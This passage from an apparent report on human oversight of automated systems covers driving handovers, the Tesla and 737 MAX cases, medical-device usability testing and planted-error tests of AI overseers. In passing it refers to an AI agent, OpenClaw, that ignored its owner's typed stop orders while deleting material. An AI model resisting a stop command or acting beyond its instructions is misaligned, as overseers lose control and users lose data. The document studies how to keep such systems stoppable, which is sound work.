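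His interventions always end automatically, which conflicts with ISO 13850's rule that only a person may restart a machine after an emergency stop. Whether a system should resume automatically depends on why the overseer intervened. A self-parking car can safely resume after a group of children has walked past, because the car was working properly and only its surroundings were unsuitable. If Yue had been able to pause OpenClaw for ten minutes, automatic resumption would have been disastrous, because the agent would still have lacked her instruction. An interface should therefore offer a timed pause for temporary circumstances and a stop without a timer for faults. If the overseer isn't sure which applies, the system should wait for a person to restart it.

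Herrmann also lists requirements for an intervention interface. People should be able to see what an intervention will do, start and end it quickly, and undo its effects where necessary. The interface should show everyone affected when an intervention begins and ends, and who is in control during it. It should also record each intervention, because frequent repeats suggest that the system needs a permanent change. For instance, if caseworkers hold refusals every week because they were based on old income records, the office should correct the rule instead of relying on caseworkers to keep catching these cases.

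According to Herrmann, no empirical studies had produced such requirements, and he knew of no complete intervention interface that researchers could test. He considers laboratory experiments difficult because people intervene in exceptional situations that researchers can't anticipate or systematically reproduce. That seems too pessimistic, since Anthropic placed a dangerous command in front of more than a thousand testers who didn't expect it, and a researcher could similarly make a test agent ignore its instructions when participants don't expect it. The experiment could compare a typed order, a stop button and a timed pause, and measure how long people take to halt the agent and how much it deletes first.

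## Handing control from an automated system to a person

In a handover, a person takes over a task that is still running, often after a long time spent on something else. The person has to find out what is happening, decide what to do next and continue the task without interruption. Stopping an AI system ends its task, so someone who stops an email agent can spend the next hour sorting out the inbox, but a driver who takes over a car at 130 km/h has to steer it correctly from the first second.

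In a handover, the time condition for intervention therefore also needs to include the time the person takes to perform the task well again. ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers transfer of control in general terms, but the requirements for automated driving are the most exact.

### Driver assistance and automated driving

A driver assistance system steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to watch the road constantly and correct the system's mistakes. This is level 2 on the scale published by the standards body SAE. From level 3 upwards, the system does all the driving under set conditions, and the driver can do something else until the car signals them to take over.

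A driver using level 2 assistance has to supervise the car and notice when something is wrong, possibly without any warning. Level 3 automation has to detect the problem and give the driver time to respond, so the driver has to be available to take over but doesn't have to supervise.

Assisted and automated driving can feel the same from the driver's seat, so drivers may lose track of which one is on, an error called mode confusion. The UN's rules for assistance systems therefore require a status display that drivers cannot mistake for the display of an automated system in the same car.

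### The handover in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which the car controls its own speed and position on the road. It permits this only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The speed limit was originally 60 km/h, but it is now 130 km/h for cars that can change lanes by themselves to reach a safe place to stop.

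While the system is driving, it monitors whether the driver could take over. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the belt, the system asks them to take over. The system must also have detected at least two signs in the last 30 seconds that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. Otherwise it warns the driver, and if the driver doesn't respond suitably within 15 seconds, it asks them to take over. A driver who falls asleep could therefore sleep for 45 seconds before the request, which is tolerable only because the car is driving itself.

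The regulation calls this request a transition demand. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver never responds. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it must come as soon as the system detects the problem.

The car keeps driving during the demand. The distances in this table assume that it holds 130 km/h and then brakes at 4 m/s², the most the regulation normally allows for this kind of stop.

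| Time since the demand began | What the car does | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a picture of hands on a steering wheel, with a sound or vibration, and turns off films and other entertainment on its own displays | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | Makes the warning stronger and adds vibration or another warning the driver can feel | 144 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Turns on the hazard lights and begins to stop | 361 m |
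| About 19 s | Comes to a standstill | 524 m |

This automatic stop is called a minimum risk manoeuvre. The car looks for the safest place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder or its own lane. After a severe failure it may begin stopping immediately. Once the car has stopped, the system switches off, and the driver cannot use it again until they restart the car.

A driver who does respond can take over in several ways:

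- by using the off switch while in control of the steering
- by turning the wheel with enough force, for long enough
- by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel
- by taking hold of the wheel after a transition demand, provided the car confirms that they are attentive

A driver who brakes without holding the wheel can slow the car, but the system keeps steering and issues a transition demand. This avoids a gap in which neither the driver nor the system is steering. The off switch also needs protection against accidental use, such as requiring a double press.

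After the driver takes over, the car must not switch automatically to a lower level of continuous assistance, because the driver might overestimate how much the car is still doing. The car may, however, reduce its steering support gradually while the driver gets used to steering again.

Drivers can also override a system by mistake. In 2026 the NTSB found that a Tesla driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down before the car hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). Regulation 157, which does not apply to Autopilot, is unusual among safety rules because it lets an automated system reduce or suppress a driver's input if that input would create an imminent risk of collision.

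Under the regulation, the car must be able to stop for an obstacle without the driver's help, because the driver has ten seconds to respond and the car could reach the obstacle sooner. At 130 km/h, it must be able to detect objects at least 150 metres ahead, a distance it covers in 4.2 seconds. Braking at 5 m/s², the deceleration the regulation uses to set detection distances, it would stop in about 130 metres.

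### How long drivers take

Researchers who study takeover usually put people in a driving simulator, let the car drive itself for a while and then ask them to resume driving. They measure how long the driver takes to act, and judge the driving afterwards by how much the car weaves in its lane, how sharply it brakes or how close it comes to a collision.

*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reports a test of 26 drivers at motorway speed with no emergency ahead. The median time to resume control was about 4.6 seconds when drivers were only watching the road and 6.1 seconds when they were reading. The slowest took almost 26 seconds, by which time the car could have stopped under Regulation 157.

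Drivers respond faster when the situation is urgent. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer when they were holding a device, which is a problem for Regulation 157 because the car can turn off its own screen but not the driver's phone. They were faster if they had already done a takeover in the same experiment, so a test that repeats the exercise will overstate how prepared people are for their first takeover on a real road.

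A person can respond quickly to a takeover request and still perform poorly. In *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, Gold and colleagues (2013) warned 32 simulator drivers either five or seven seconds before the car reached the limit of what it could handle. Drivers with five seconds decided more quickly but generally drove worse. An average response time of two or three seconds may therefore show only that people hurry when they have little time.

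Steering takes much longer to recover. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, switched off a simulated car's automation either at regular intervals or after drivers had looked away from the road for some time. In both cases, drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. A car at 130 km/h travels at least 1.2 kilometres in that time. Drivers can therefore steer well below their normal standard for another half a minute after the car has completed the handover, which supports the rule that lets steering assistance fade out gradually.

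### Why hands on the wheel are not enough

A driver can hold the wheel and look at the road without understanding that they need to act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this on a test track. Drivers supervised a highly reliable assistance system for 30 minutes while following another car. The car in front then changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a bag of rubbish in the road, and the system did not react.

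Reminders had kept the drivers' hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still hit the object while looking at it. Explicit instructions about the system's limits did not prevent this either. According to Victor and colleagues, the drivers crashed because half an hour of faultless driving had led them to expect the car to deal with the object.

In terms of the four steps of oversight, these drivers perceived the danger but did not understand that they had to intervene. Neither a steering-wheel sensor nor an eye-tracking camera can detect this failure. Under Regulation 157, taking hold of the wheel during a transition demand ends the automation only if the driver is also attentive. But the regulation measures attention by the direction of the driver's gaze or head, and the 21 drivers would presumably have passed that test.

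### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's level 2 system, Autopilot, combines cruise control that adapts to traffic with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. In August 2021 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating 11 incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas using Autosteer.

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the summary that closed the investigation, covers 956 reported crashes. The investigators set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. They sorted the remaining 467 into three groups:

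| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to | 211 |
| The car left the road after the driver had switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 |
| The car left the road in slippery conditions | 145 |

NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. The system also encouraged confidence because it was easy to turn on and did much of the driving. The regulator identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part.

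These figures show how supervision fails, but not whether driving with Autopilot is more dangerous than driving without it, because NHTSA's summary gives no distances driven. The 211 frontal crashes suggest drivers who were not watching or not ready to act. In the 111 accidental disengagements, a driver may have turned the wheel slightly without realising that they were now the only one steering. That driver needs a clear signal that Autosteer has switched off, and more attention warnings would do little to help.

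On 12 December 2023 Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 cars. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) describes the defect as controls whose "prominence and scope" may not be sufficient to prevent misuse of the system. The company did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but issued the recall to settle the investigation. Depending on the car's hardware, the remedy, a software update, would:

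- make visual alerts more prominent
- make Autosteer simpler to turn on and off
- add checks when drivers turn it on, use it away from controlled-access highways or approach traffic controls
- eventually suspend a driver's use of Autosteer after repeated failures to pay attention

NHTSA closed its investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened another the same day to find out whether the remedy worked. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (NHTSA, 2024) lists 20 crashes of the same three types in updated cars and cites concerns from the agency's preliminary tests. We cannot tell from 20 crashes whether the update reduced the risk without knowing how far the updated cars had driven. A stronger criticism is that part of the remedy applied only if the owner chose it and could easily be reversed by the driver, since the people most likely to turn off a restriction on inattentive driving are probably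 those who most need it.

By 28 January 2026, Tesla had updated the software in 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of those recalled, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure does not measure whether drivers now supervise better, and NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion on this. In 2026 the agency also stepped up a separate investigation, covering about 3.2 million cars, into Tesla's more capable Full Self-Driving software. One of its concerns is whether the software warns drivers adequately in real conditions, according to heise online's *Tesla's remote control function*.

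### UN Regulation 171 and supervised driving

The UN's rules for level 2 systems are in Regulation 171, which came into force in September 2024. The United States does not apply it, so it had no bearing on the recall. The text in the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) requires cars to monitor both the driver's hands and the driver's eyes. Above 10 km/h, the original version sets these latest times for the car to react:

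| | First request | Stronger request | Car begins to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver looks away | 5 s | 8 s | 18 s |
| Driver lets go of the wheel | 5 s | 15 s | 25 s |
| Driver lets go but is still watching the road | 10 s | 20 s | 30 s |

If the driver keeps looking away, the car must tell them within 13 seconds to take direct control. If the car has to stop more than once because the driver is inattentive, the driver can't use the system again until they next start the car. Steering against the system must never take more than 50 newtons of force, roughly enough to lift a five-kilogram weight.

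These rules work much better for long lapses in attention than for short ones. At 130 km/h, a driver can look away for 180 metres before the car must alert them, and for 650 metres before it must begin stopping. A level 2 system may encounter something it cannot handle at any point in that distance, and there is no general requirement for it to cope without the driver.

The regulation also acknowledges that the better a system works, the more its driver is likely to trust it and the less closely they will supervise it. It adds that driver monitoring detects physical signs of inattention but is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement". The drivers who hit the object they were looking at were cognitively disengaged.

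Since then, regulators have allowed assistance systems to do more. Amendments summarised in *UN R171* (2024) by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, let cars start manoeuvres by themselves and leave out some requests to hold the wheel. They became binding on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025). BMW soon gained approval in Germany for a hands-off system under the regulation (Robotics and Automation News, 2025). In April 2026 the task force responsible for the rules proposed allowing hands-off driving at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads as well (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The UN working party on automated vehicles adopted an amended version of the proposal in May and sent it for a vote in November.

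Some governments raised concerns when the working party discussed a further series of amendments in January, according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026). Norway's representative welcomed the stronger driver monitoring but warned that the extra hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring assistance too close to automation. China's representative asked for evidence that the earlier versions had been safe enough. The task force's chair answered that each new series adds uses and is not meant to correct safety problems in the last one. That explains why the rules keep changing, but it isn't evidence that the earlier versions were safe.

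### China's rules

In September 2025 China's industry ministry published a draft of mandatory safety requirements for level 2 systems, which it planned to apply from 2027. Like Regulation 171, the draft requires cars to monitor whether drivers are holding the wheel and watching the road. The Chinese representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that work on the national standard was continuing. In May a Chinese expert objected that the UN's idea of a "highway-like" road did not fit how China classifies roads, so the two sets of rules may differ on where drivers can let go of the wheel.

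The ministry had already told carmakers in April 2025 not to advertise driver assistance as "autonomous" or "smart" driving, after a crash in March killed three people in a Xiaomi SU7. According to Xiaomi's published timeline, the assistance system was driving at 116 km/h when it warned of an obstacle and began to slow down. The driver took over about a second later, and the car hit a concrete barrier within another one to three seconds.

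That driver responded very quickly compared with drivers in the takeover experiments. Accurate advertising might make drivers more watchful before a warning, but no change to the warning's design could have made up for how late it came.

### Closer monitoring or less reliance on takeover

Supporters of closer monitoring can point to the 211 frontal crashes in NHTSA's analysis where an attentive driver would have had time to respond. Millions of cars already have assistance systems that need supervision, and better monitoring is one of the few improvements these cars can still receive, if they have a suitable camera. Regulators could also shorten the permitted lapses in attention. At 130 km/h, a car travels 180 metres in the five seconds before the first request, and cutting that to two seconds would reduce the distance to 72 metres.

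Driver monitoring becomes less adequate as the system improves. Suppose an assistance system makes one dangerous mistake in every 1,000 hours, and a driver uses it for 300 hours a year. The driver will have to correct a mistake about once every three years, with no practice in between and no particular reason to expect it that day. Even if a camera makes them look at the road, it can't make them expect the car to fail. More frequent warnings may also annoy attentive drivers, who may then look for ways to avoid them.

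The alternative is to let the person take over when possible but make sure nobody is hurt if they don't. Regulation 157 does this on certain roads, and regulators are extending the idea. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, the draft regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months.

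This approach also has a serious weakness, because a car can hand over or stop safely only if it recognises that it has a problem. If its sensors miss a load that has fallen off a truck, it won't issue a transition demand, and the driver may be watching a film. A supervising driver might have seen the load. Automation that doesn't rely on takeover therefore needs much better evidence that it can detect its own limits, which for now restricts where it can operate.

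On balance, the evidence favours treating a rapid takeover as an extra protection that the design does not depend on. If harm can occur in four seconds and many drivers need six to take over, a designer should not rely on the driver to prevent it, however good the alert is. Closer monitoring is worthwhile in cars that already depend on supervision, but it is a poor reason to let those cars do more, because it cannot detect the misplaced trust that a more capable system creates. Norway's objection to the latest amendments therefore seems sound, at least until someone produces the safety data that China asked for.

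The same reasoning applies to AI systems that hand over less urgent work. Suppose an AI agent is moving a customer database and finds a conflict it cannot resolve. It could bring the database to a consistent state, show the engineer which records it has moved and what went wrong, and wait until the engineer explicitly accepts the task. If nobody accepts within an hour, it could restore the old database. This would give the engineer time to understand the problem and keep the service working for customers even if the engineer was asleep.

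## Testing whether people can oversee the system

Designers can find out whether a half-asleep engineer could take over a database migration by asking some engineers to try. Makers of medical devices have run this kind of test for years, and much of their method also works for AI oversight.

### Improving a design and validating it

IEC 62366-1, the international standard on usability engineering for medical devices, requires two kinds of evaluation. In a formative evaluation, the team looks for problems while it can still change the design. In a summative evaluation, the team checks whether people can use the finished interface safely. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, calls summative evaluation "human factors validation testing".

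The agency revised this guidance in August 2026, mainly to align its terms with current standards. *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Emergo by UL, reports that the core expectations for testing have not changed. Research Collective, another consultancy, expects existing test programmes to need few if any substantive changes. Manufacturers may use a different approach if it satisfies the law.

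| | Formative test | Validation test |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find weaknesses and use errors | Show that intended users can use the device without serious use errors |
| Design | A prototype, or part of one | The final design, including labels, instructions and training |
| Participants | Can include the company's employees | Representative users, and employees only in rare cases |
| Tasks | Whatever the team wants to study | Every critical task |
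| Thinking aloud | Allowed | Not allowed, because people don't normally work that way |

If a validation test uncovers design flaws, it in effect becomes another formative test. The company has to fix the flaws and test again, which is a good reason to look for them earlier.

### Finding the critical tasks

Some colonoscopy software analyzes the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a lesion. The doctor decides what to remove, and so is both the software's user and its overseer.

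Under IEC 62366-1, the company first describes who will use the device, for what, and where. For the lesion detector, the users might be specialists and trainees who do ten procedures a day in a dim room while a nurse talks to them. The company then identifies possible use errors and the harm each could cause.

The FDA calls a task critical if doing it wrongly, or not doing it, could cause serious harm, which includes compromised medical care. It considers the severity of the harm more than its probability, because companies can rarely estimate how often a use error will happen, and many errors are found only by watching people use the device. IEC 62366-1 organises the same work around "hazard-related use scenarios", situations in which a use error could cause harm.

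An analysis of the lesion detector might include these critical tasks:

| Task | Possible use error | Possible harm | Design measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect areas without a box | The doctor moves on because no box appeared | A missed cancer | Remove the "no lesions found" message |
| Judge each boxed area | The doctor removes healthy tissue | Bleeding or a perforated bowel | Add a close-up view without the box |
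| Notice that detection has stopped | The doctor takes the lack of boxes to mean there are no lesions | A missed cancer | Show a red border and sound an alert |

The FDA prefers companies to remove a hazard through design. Its second choice is a protective measure, such as an alert, and its last is information, such as a warning in the manual or a training course. People forget training and may not have the manual at hand, so a training slide on automation bias would be the weakest option for the lesion detector.

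### Running the validation test

Most validation tests simulate the device's use. For example, doctors could examine a physical model of a bowel while the detector runs on prepared video, and at some point the testers would make the detector freeze. The FDA expects the simulation to include any conditions that might affect performance, such as poor lighting, distractions and several alarms at once.

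Participants should receive the same training as real users. Testers then have to wait before starting the test, sometimes for an hour and sometimes for days, to allow for people forgetting some of what they learned. If real users would have the manual, participants get it too, but testers don't tell them to read it.

The company defines success for each task in advance. Observers record use errors and also close calls, in which a participant makes a mistake but corrects it before it would have caused harm. The testers ask separate, open questions about knowledge that is hard to observe, such as whether a doctor knows that the detector was never trained on children.

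Testers interview each participant only after the tasks. Interviews cannot replace observation, because a participant may make several use errors without noticing any and have no complaints. The FDA also advises against timing tasks unless speed matters clinically. It does matter for many oversight tasks. For example, a doctor needs to notice a frozen detector before withdrawing the camera.

### Analysing each use error

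Suppose three of 15 doctors miss the frozen detector. The FDA doesn't use numerical pass marks for these tests, so the device doesn't pass just because 80% of the doctors noticed. The company has to find out why each of the three missed it and whether a better design would have helped. If two thought the red border meant that the video was recording, the company should change the signal. If the third never looked at the edge of the screen, the company should also move the signal.

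The FDA gives a similar example involving an infusion set, which delivers fluid into a patient's bloodstream. Three participants start to flush the line before disconnecting it from the patient. Two others complete the task correctly but say in the interview that the same screen confused them. The company redesigns the screen and tests again, and nobody makes the error. A test that counted only failures would have missed the confusion reported by the two participants who succeeded.

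In another of the agency's examples, a user ignores a real overheating warning because the device has raised so many false alarms. The first remedy the agency lists is to reduce the false alarms. A lesion detector that keeps drawing boxes around bubbles could have the same problem, and a louder alert wouldn't solve it.

Sometimes the test causes the error. A participant might not check a component's expiry date because they assume the testers supplied a fresh one. The FDA accepts such explanations, but if a company needs many of them, the test was probably too unrealistic and the company may have to repeat it.

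A company can't deal with a serious use error by promising to fix the design in the next version, or by promising more training without data showing that the training works. It may leave a risk in place only if reducing it further is impossible or impractical and the device's benefits outweigh the risk.

This method is good at showing why people fail, but it doesn't measure how often they catch the AI's mistakes. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices adds a second kind of evidence, the performance of the "human-AI team". For medical images this usually means a reader study, which compares doctors' accuracy with and without the software. Because a reader study measures joint accuracy, the company should also report separately how doctors did on the lesions the software missed.

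### What 15 participants can show

The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. If specialists and trainees would use the lesion detector differently, the company should recruit at least 30.

Suppose a use error affects a share p of users. The chance that one participant doesn't make it is 1 − p, and the chance that none of n participants makes it is (1 − p)^n. The probability that the test reveals the error at least once is therefore

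1 − (1 − p)^n

A test with 15 participants has a 79% chance (1 − 0.9^15) of revealing an error that affects 10% of users, but only a 14% chance of revealing one that affects 1%.

Even if all 15 participants succeed, the true failure rate could be substantial. By the same formula, if it were 18%, all 15 would still succeed about 5% of the time (0.82^15 ≈ 0.05), so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 18%.

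| Participants | Chance of seeing an error that affects 10% of users | Chance of seeing an error that affects 1% of users | Upper bound if nobody fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 5% | 45% |
| 15 | 79% | 14% | 18% |
| 30 | 96% | 26% | 10% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 63% | 3% |
| 300 | Almost 100% | 95% | 1% |

The FDA bases its minimum on a 2003 study by Faulkner, in which 60 people with varying experience tested one piece of software. Samples of 15 found 97% of the known problems on average, and at least 90%. Samples of five found 86% on average, but as few as 55%. These figures are much higher than 14% but aren't comparable to it, because they measure the share of one program's known problems that a sample finds. A sample that finds most of them can still easily miss a rare one that could kill someone.

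The formula assumes that every user is equally likely to make the error. The FDA points out that this is unrealistic because the chance depends on people's skills, experience and surroundings. If only doctors at the end of a night shift miss the frozen detector, a company that tests 15 rested doctors could have almost no chance of seeing the error, and adding more rested doctors would barely help.

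Fifteen people are enough for the FDA's purpose, which is to find design flaws at a reasonable cost, but far too few to support a claim that overseers almost never fail.

### Full-scale tests of nuclear control rooms

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects a more demanding test of new control rooms. Its staff review them against NUREG-0711, *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model*, last revised in 2012. It covers the design process from studying lessons from other plants to monitoring how operators perform after the control room opens.

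Its main test is called integrated system validation. Complete crews of plant operators work in a full-scale simulator that reproduces the controls, displays and plant behaviour. They use the real procedures to deal with normal operation, equipment failures and accidents. The designer has to test minimum as well as normal staffing, and members of the design team can't act as operators.

The evaluators measure whether the plant stays within safe limits, whether operators complete their tasks, how well they understand the situation and how heavy their workload is. They decide beforehand which measures determine whether the design passes, and use the others to help explain the result. If a crew keeps the plant safe but misunderstands what was wrong with it, the evaluators would want to investigate even though the crew passed.

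This differs usefully from the medical-device approach because it sets pass criteria and tests a whole crew, whose members can catch each other's mistakes or all follow the same wrong diagnosis. An organisation that relies on two reviewers to confirm a face match should likewise test reviewers in pairs.

Full-scale tests are expensive, and a plant has a limited number of crews. With six crews, the chance of seeing an error that affects one crew in ten is only 47%. Evaluators partly make up for this by running many scenarios and using several measures. Operators also train until their performance is stable, so the results are a poor guide to how newcomers would perform. Such a test would be excessive for most AI systems but reasonable for one that helps run a power grid.

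### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Both involved MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down by adjusting the tail. In each crash, a false reading from a single sensor activated MCAS when the aircraft was flying normally.

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. In its safety assessment, it assumed that pilots would recognise the tail's movement as a familiar kind of fault, counteract it and, if necessary, switch off the motor responsible. The company tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would.

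According to a 2019 NTSB report, when Boeing simulated MCAS wrongly pushing the nose down, it did not simulate the sensor failure that could cause this. In the 737 MAX accidents, that failure also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and set off alerts about unreliable airspeed and altitude. The pilots had to work out which of several apparent problems to deal with first while MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

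Boeing's test therefore showed only that pilots could respond to one clear symptom. A congressional investigation later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond, even in a simulator, when the assumed time was four seconds. Recovery was possible, since another crew had managed it on the same aircraft the evening before the first crash by switching off the motor. But a safety assessment that relies on the pilots' response needs to establish how reliably ordinary crews can recover.

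The US rule on flight-deck design, 14 CFR 25.1302, addresses this directly. The manufacturer must show that trained crew members can safely perform all their tasks with the equipment, both individually and "in combination" with other equipment. The rule also requires that:

- information is clear, and people can use the controls as quickly as the task demands
- the equipment behaves predictably and lets the crew intervene
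- the crew can see the effects of their actions where safety depends on it
- the equipment helps the crew to manage errors that are reasonably to be expected, as far as practicable

Boeing launched the MAX in 2011, two years before the rule was issued, so the comparison illustrates what the rule requires and isn't evidence that Boeing broke it. The NTSB recommended that Boeing reassess its assumptions about pilots to account for all the alerts a failure could produce. Boeing changed the software so that MCAS compares two sensors and can't keep pushing the nose down after a single false reading. This change follows the FDA's order of preference because safety depends less on the crew's response.

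Testers of an AI system should start from an underlying fault and reproduce all its effects on the overseer's screen. Suppose a database failure gives old income records to a model that recommends decisions on benefits applications. The same failure might also leave caseworkers with a slow screen, missing documents and 40 "unusual application" alerts. Testers would learn little about whether caseworkers could cope with this by showing them one wrong recommendation on an otherwise normal day.

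### Checklists and empirical tests

AI regulators have not settled on a test for oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range of possible tests. At one end, an auditor goes through a checklist derived from Article 14 of the EU AI Act. At the other, researchers observe people overseeing the system and record whether they detect wrong outputs and intervene correctly.

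The checklist might cover whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias, whether the overseer has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. A small company can complete it cheaply, without hiring psychologists. But a system can pass every item even if its overseers miss nearly every error. The list could also grow indefinitely, since an auditor might ask about the overseer's skills, the length of a shift and many other details. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always justify it afterwards as the best available.

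An empirical test measures whether oversight works, but it requires time and expertise, and its results may not apply to another workplace. Some errors also have no agreed definition. This is a particular problem for fairness, because its definitions conflict. If testers can't agree whether a recommendation is unfair, they can't judge whether the overseer was right to reject it.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the checklist with empirical testing, for example by adding a test when the checklist gives an unclear result. That condition seems too weak, because a checklist is most misleading when a system clearly passes it. It would be better to use the checklist to reject systems early. If people can't override the output, no experiment is needed to show that oversight will fail. A high-risk system that passes the checklist should then be tested with people.

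Between the two comes a test of the controls themselves. ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2024), a technical specification also known as ISO/IEC TS 25058, lists four things that testers can check about each control function. For an email agent's stop command, they would be:

- **Correctness:** does the agent stop when it receives the command, and carry on as before when it receives an invalid one?
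- **Duration:** how long does each part of the process take?
- **Reliability:** does the command still work when testers deliberately introduce faults, such as an overloaded server?
- **Number of operations:** how many steps does the owner have to take?

The specification sets no thresholds, because suitable thresholds vary between systems, and ISO/IEC has marked it for revision. A system can also pass these checks without any person taking part, since test software can send the commands. OpenClaw's original stop command might have passed, but the agent's owner typed three different orders that didn't work. Testers should first check that the stop function works, then ask people to stop the agent without telling them how.

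### Planted errors and rare failures

To measure how often overseers catch errors, testers need cases where the testers already know the AI is wrong. They can wait for real errors or plant some, as in the "forced error" mode recommended by Spain's AI agency. Planting errors is faster and lets testers show every overseer the same ones.

The planted errors should resemble those the system makes. A benefits model is more likely to use an outdated income than to award an absurdly large amount, so a test full of absurd amounts would overstate how well overseers catch its errors. Testers also have to keep the hard cases. The FDA's draft guidance describes two hypothetical apps that detect skin disease with the same diagnostic model. One appears more accurate because it rejects more photographs as low quality, and many of those are difficult cases. Dropping "unclear" cases from an oversight test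 would likewise make the overseers appear more accurate than they are.

The system's output should be correct in most of the test cases, so that testers can also count false alarms. The overseers should have their usual workload and complete each correction, not just notice the error.

Testers can easily overstate how precise the result is. Suppose 20 caseworkers each see ten planted errors and together catch 140 of the 200, a rate of 70%. If every catch were independent, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way. But if 14 caseworkers caught everything and six caught nothing, the sample is effectively 20 people, and the margin is about 20 points. The individual results are then more useful than the average, because they show that six people shouldn't be doing this job without help.

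Rare errors are harder to test realistically. If the benefits model is wrong once in 1,000 cases, a caseworker who handles 20 cases a day would encounter an error about every 50 working days. Observing 30 natural errors would take 1,500 days of caseworkers' time. Planting an error in one of every 100 cases cuts this to 150 days, and planting one in every ten cases cuts it to 15.

The faster test probably overstates how many errors people will catch in daily work, because people are likely to be more alert when errors are common, as the experiments on approval prompts suggested. An organisation could run its test with errors in one in ten cases and again with errors in one in 50. If the catch rate drops sharply, it should expect an even lower rate in daily work.

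Another option is to plant occasional errors in live work. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and telling the screener afterwards. In a benefits office, the software would have to intercept every planted error before it affected an applicant, including errors that caseworkers approve. If the office can't guarantee this, it should plant the errors in a test environment instead. Caseworkers should know that the office plants errors, but not when, because secret tests could make them suspect that every odd case is a trap.

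Some failures are so unusual that they can surprise an overseer only once. A doctor who has seen a lesion detector freeze will watch for it to happen again. To measure first reactions, testers need many participants who each see the failure once, so they again need the sample sizes in the table above. If even 300 participants would be too few to show that a rare failure is under control, the designer has to limit the harm in some other way.

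### Retesting after a model update

AI models change far more often than control rooms do. Langer and colleagues leave open whether a company should repeat an oversight test after each update or when the overseers change.

The FDA's rules on applications to sell a device show how difficult this is. In May 2026 the agency finalised separate guidance on how much human factors evidence companies should submit. *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (Lenz, 2026) describes three categories. In the first, a company that has modified a device may submit only a conclusion and a short summary if the interface, users, uses, surroundings, training and labelling stay the same. The second calls for an explanation of why no validation results are needed, and the third for a full report with a validation test.

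One of the FDA's examples is software that detects gastrointestinal lesions. *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (Fiala and Maiorana, 2026), by two members of the agency's human factors team, places an update to the software's detection algorithm in the first category because the interface doesn't change. In the sample wording, the company states that it is providing no additional human factors test data.

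This makes sense for testing whether doctors can still read the screen, but less so for testing oversight, because doctors adapt to how often the software is right. Suppose the old algorithm misses ten lesions in 100, and doctors find six of those ten themselves. The new one misses five, but doctors have come to rely on it and find only one of the five. Four lesions go undetected in both cases, and the doctors' catch rate has fallen from 60% to 20% even though the interface is the same.

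The category determines only what a company submits to the FDA. Fiala confirmed at the event that it doesn't change which human factors work the company should do, according to the FDA's transcript. Companies also have to provide other evidence of how well an algorithm performs. When a change affects critical tasks, a company may still be able to submit a rationale instead of a new validation test. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, reports that the rationale should include objective evidence that the existing risk controls still work. For an AI system, a planted-error test would be good evidence.

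The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices also suggests monitoring performance after sale, including changes in users' behaviour. The guidance is still a draft, but *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency has made finalising it a top priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

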